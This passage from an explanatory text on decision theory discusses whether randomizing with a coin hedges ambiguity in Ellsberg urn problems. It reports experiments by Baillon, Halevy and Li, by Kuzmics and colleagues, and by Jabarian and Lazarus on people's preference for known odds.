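Raiffa's last premise meets the same difficulty as the manager's random choice among five projects, because another option may look better after the draw. A player who thinks the share of red lies between 0.4 and 0.7 values red alone at 0.4, black alone at 0.3 and the coin at 0.5. If the coin lands tails and selects black, the player would rather switch to red. Tossing again looks better still, and so does Urn II if it is still on offer. Kuzmics and colleagues observe that such a player could keep tossing forever, or might finally take the bet with known odds.

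A third party could enforce the result of the toss, as with random business plans. For players without one, theorists reach opposite conclusions from different assumptions about commitment. Saito cites Kuzmics's result that people behave as if they were neutral to ambiguity if they can randomize mentally, commit to the outcome and believe that the toss removes uncertainty. He also cites Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, who show that people have no preference for randomizing if they are dynamically consistent, meaning that a plan they make in advance must still look best when the time comes to carry it out. If each bet is worth 0.3 after the toss, a consistent player cannot value the toss at more than 0.3 beforehand.

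The dispute matters for economic models such as the one in *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023), where an employer benefits from leaving an ambiguity-averse worker unsure which payment rule will apply. This advantage disappears if the worker can randomize over actions, for the same reason that the coin neutralizes Urn I. The paper's main results therefore assume that the worker doesn't randomize. The paper defends this assumption with Bade's condition of dynamic semi-consistency, which rules out the kind of randomization that would undo the employer's gain.

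### When the experimenter tosses the coin

Experimenters often ask for several choices and pay for one at random, which can give participants an unintended hedge. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, tested whether people use it. Participants saw two bags with two chips each. Bag K held one red chip and one blue chip, while each chip in Bag U could be either color. A winning bet paid €10 from Bag K and €10.20 from Bag U, so anyone who chose Bag K gave up 20 cents of the prize for known odds.

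In the control group of 84 people, each person picked a color and then a bag. Two groups of 87 chose a bag for red and a bag for blue, and a random device picked the color that counted. It did so before the choices in one group and after someone had drawn the chips in the other. Someone who takes Bag U both times has a 50% chance of €10.20 whatever the bag contains, which is better than a 50% chance of €10 from Bag K. Two other groups, of 87 and 89, made six choices each.

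In the control group, 50% chose the known bag. With two choices, only 28.7% (random selection first) and 25.3% (random selection last) chose it for both colors, and the groups with six choices gave similar results. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants treated their choices as one problem, with the random selection as a hedge, and the other half considered each choice separately. This estimate of half comes from comparing groups, so it does not identify which individuals hedged.

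Random guessing would also produce 50% and 25%, but it would spread the four possible pairs of choices evenly. Of the 174 people who made two choices, 72 took Bag U both times and only 15 took Bag U for red and Bag K for blue. In the six-choice groups, most people who were not strongly ambiguity-averse were neutral or mildly averse, so the hedge had not made them prefer unknown odds.

The timing of the random selection made no significant difference, although Saito's model gives the late version more hedging value whenever *δ* is below 1. A follow-up with 215 people tested whether it mattered when the experimenter filled Bag U. In both Saito's account and Ke and Zhang's, a random selection made before the experimenter fills the bag gives no protection. Even so, the share choosing known odds was 11 percentage points lower with a random selection than without one. This evidence is weak (*p*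 = 0.093), and the pandemic stopped the study before it reached its planned 80 people per group. When people made only one choice, filling the bag afterwards had no detectable effect, which suggests that few of them were mentally tossing a coin.

### A bet that the coin always beats

Kuzmics and colleagues made the known odds slightly worse than a coin's. One urn contained 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and the other contained 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown mix. Each of 364 students in California made one choice, with a $10 prize for a winning bet. Everyone could bet on white, green or yellow. Some could also let a coin choose between green and yellow, which a student monitor tossed after drawing the balls. The coin bet wins with probability 50% whichever ball comes up, so it dominates white, which wins with probability 49%.

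Before choosing, some students watched short videos. The video favoring hedging first fixed the color of the ball, then averaged over the coin toss to find the chance of winning. The video against hedging first fixed the result of the toss and pointed out that the chance of winning was then unknown. Raiffa and his critics disagree over these two orders of averaging. Both videos were accurate, and neither recommended a choice. Students without the coin bet also heard how to use an imaginary coin.

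| Videos | White, no coin bet on offer | White, coin bet on offer | Coin, when on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| For hedging | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Against hedging | not tested | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

Offering the coin bet did not by itself significantly change the share betting on white, which was 45% without it and 37% with it. After both videos, the share was 58% without the coin bet and 23% with it. Kuzmics and colleagues interpret this as support for models of ambiguity aversion. Under these models, students may bet on white when they can only imagine a coin, but not when the experimenter offers the coin bet. This interpretation deserves some caution because they thought of the comparison between 58% and 23%, which is highly significant, only after seeing the data. Without the coin bet, the change in choices after both videos was not significant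 (*p* = 0.142). With it, the fall in bets on white from 37% to 23% was borderline (*p* = 0.057).

The videos clearly affected choices, though the direction of the effect is less clear. They contained no new information about the chances, yet when the coin bet was on offer, the share of students choosing it rose from 26% to 67% after the video in its favor. Many students had evidently not understood the problem when they first heard it described in full. Choosing known odds in an Ellsberg experiment may therefore be a mistake rather than a settled preference.

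### Mistakes and reasons

Kuzmics and colleagues count a choice as reasonable for a person who still makes it after thorough reflection. By that test, the 23% who bet on white after both videos are the hardest to defend. The monitor tossed the coin last and the experimenter carried out the result, so neither an early toss nor a lack of commitment explains their choice, and neither do the models of Saito and of Ke and Zhang. They may have misunderstood, since two videos totalling about five minutes allow only modest reflection.

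The 58% who bet on white without the coin bet are harder to judge. They may have doubted that they could toss a fair coin in their heads, expected to abandon the result, or rejected Raiffa's order of averaging. The first two reasons are practical, and would disappear if someone else tossed a real coin and placed the bet accordingly. The third is a disagreement about how to value a gamble, and counting people's choices can't show who is right. An experiment could separate the three explanations by offering a real coin that participants must toss but may then ignore.

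Some people also avoid unknown odds when they don't need a hedge. In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, Jabarian and Lazarus (2023) study a bet that wins if two draws from the same urn, with the first ball replaced, have the same color. If a share *θ* of the balls is red and the rest are black, the bet wins with probability *θ*² + (1 − *θ*)², which is ½ when the colors are equally common and higher otherwise. With 60 red balls and 40 black, for example, it is 0.52. Many participants still chose the urn known to have equal numbers of each color. Worst-case reasoning doesn't recommend that choice, because the unknown urn is at least as good whatever it contains. A preference for known odds is therefore not, by itself, evidence that people follow Wald's rule.
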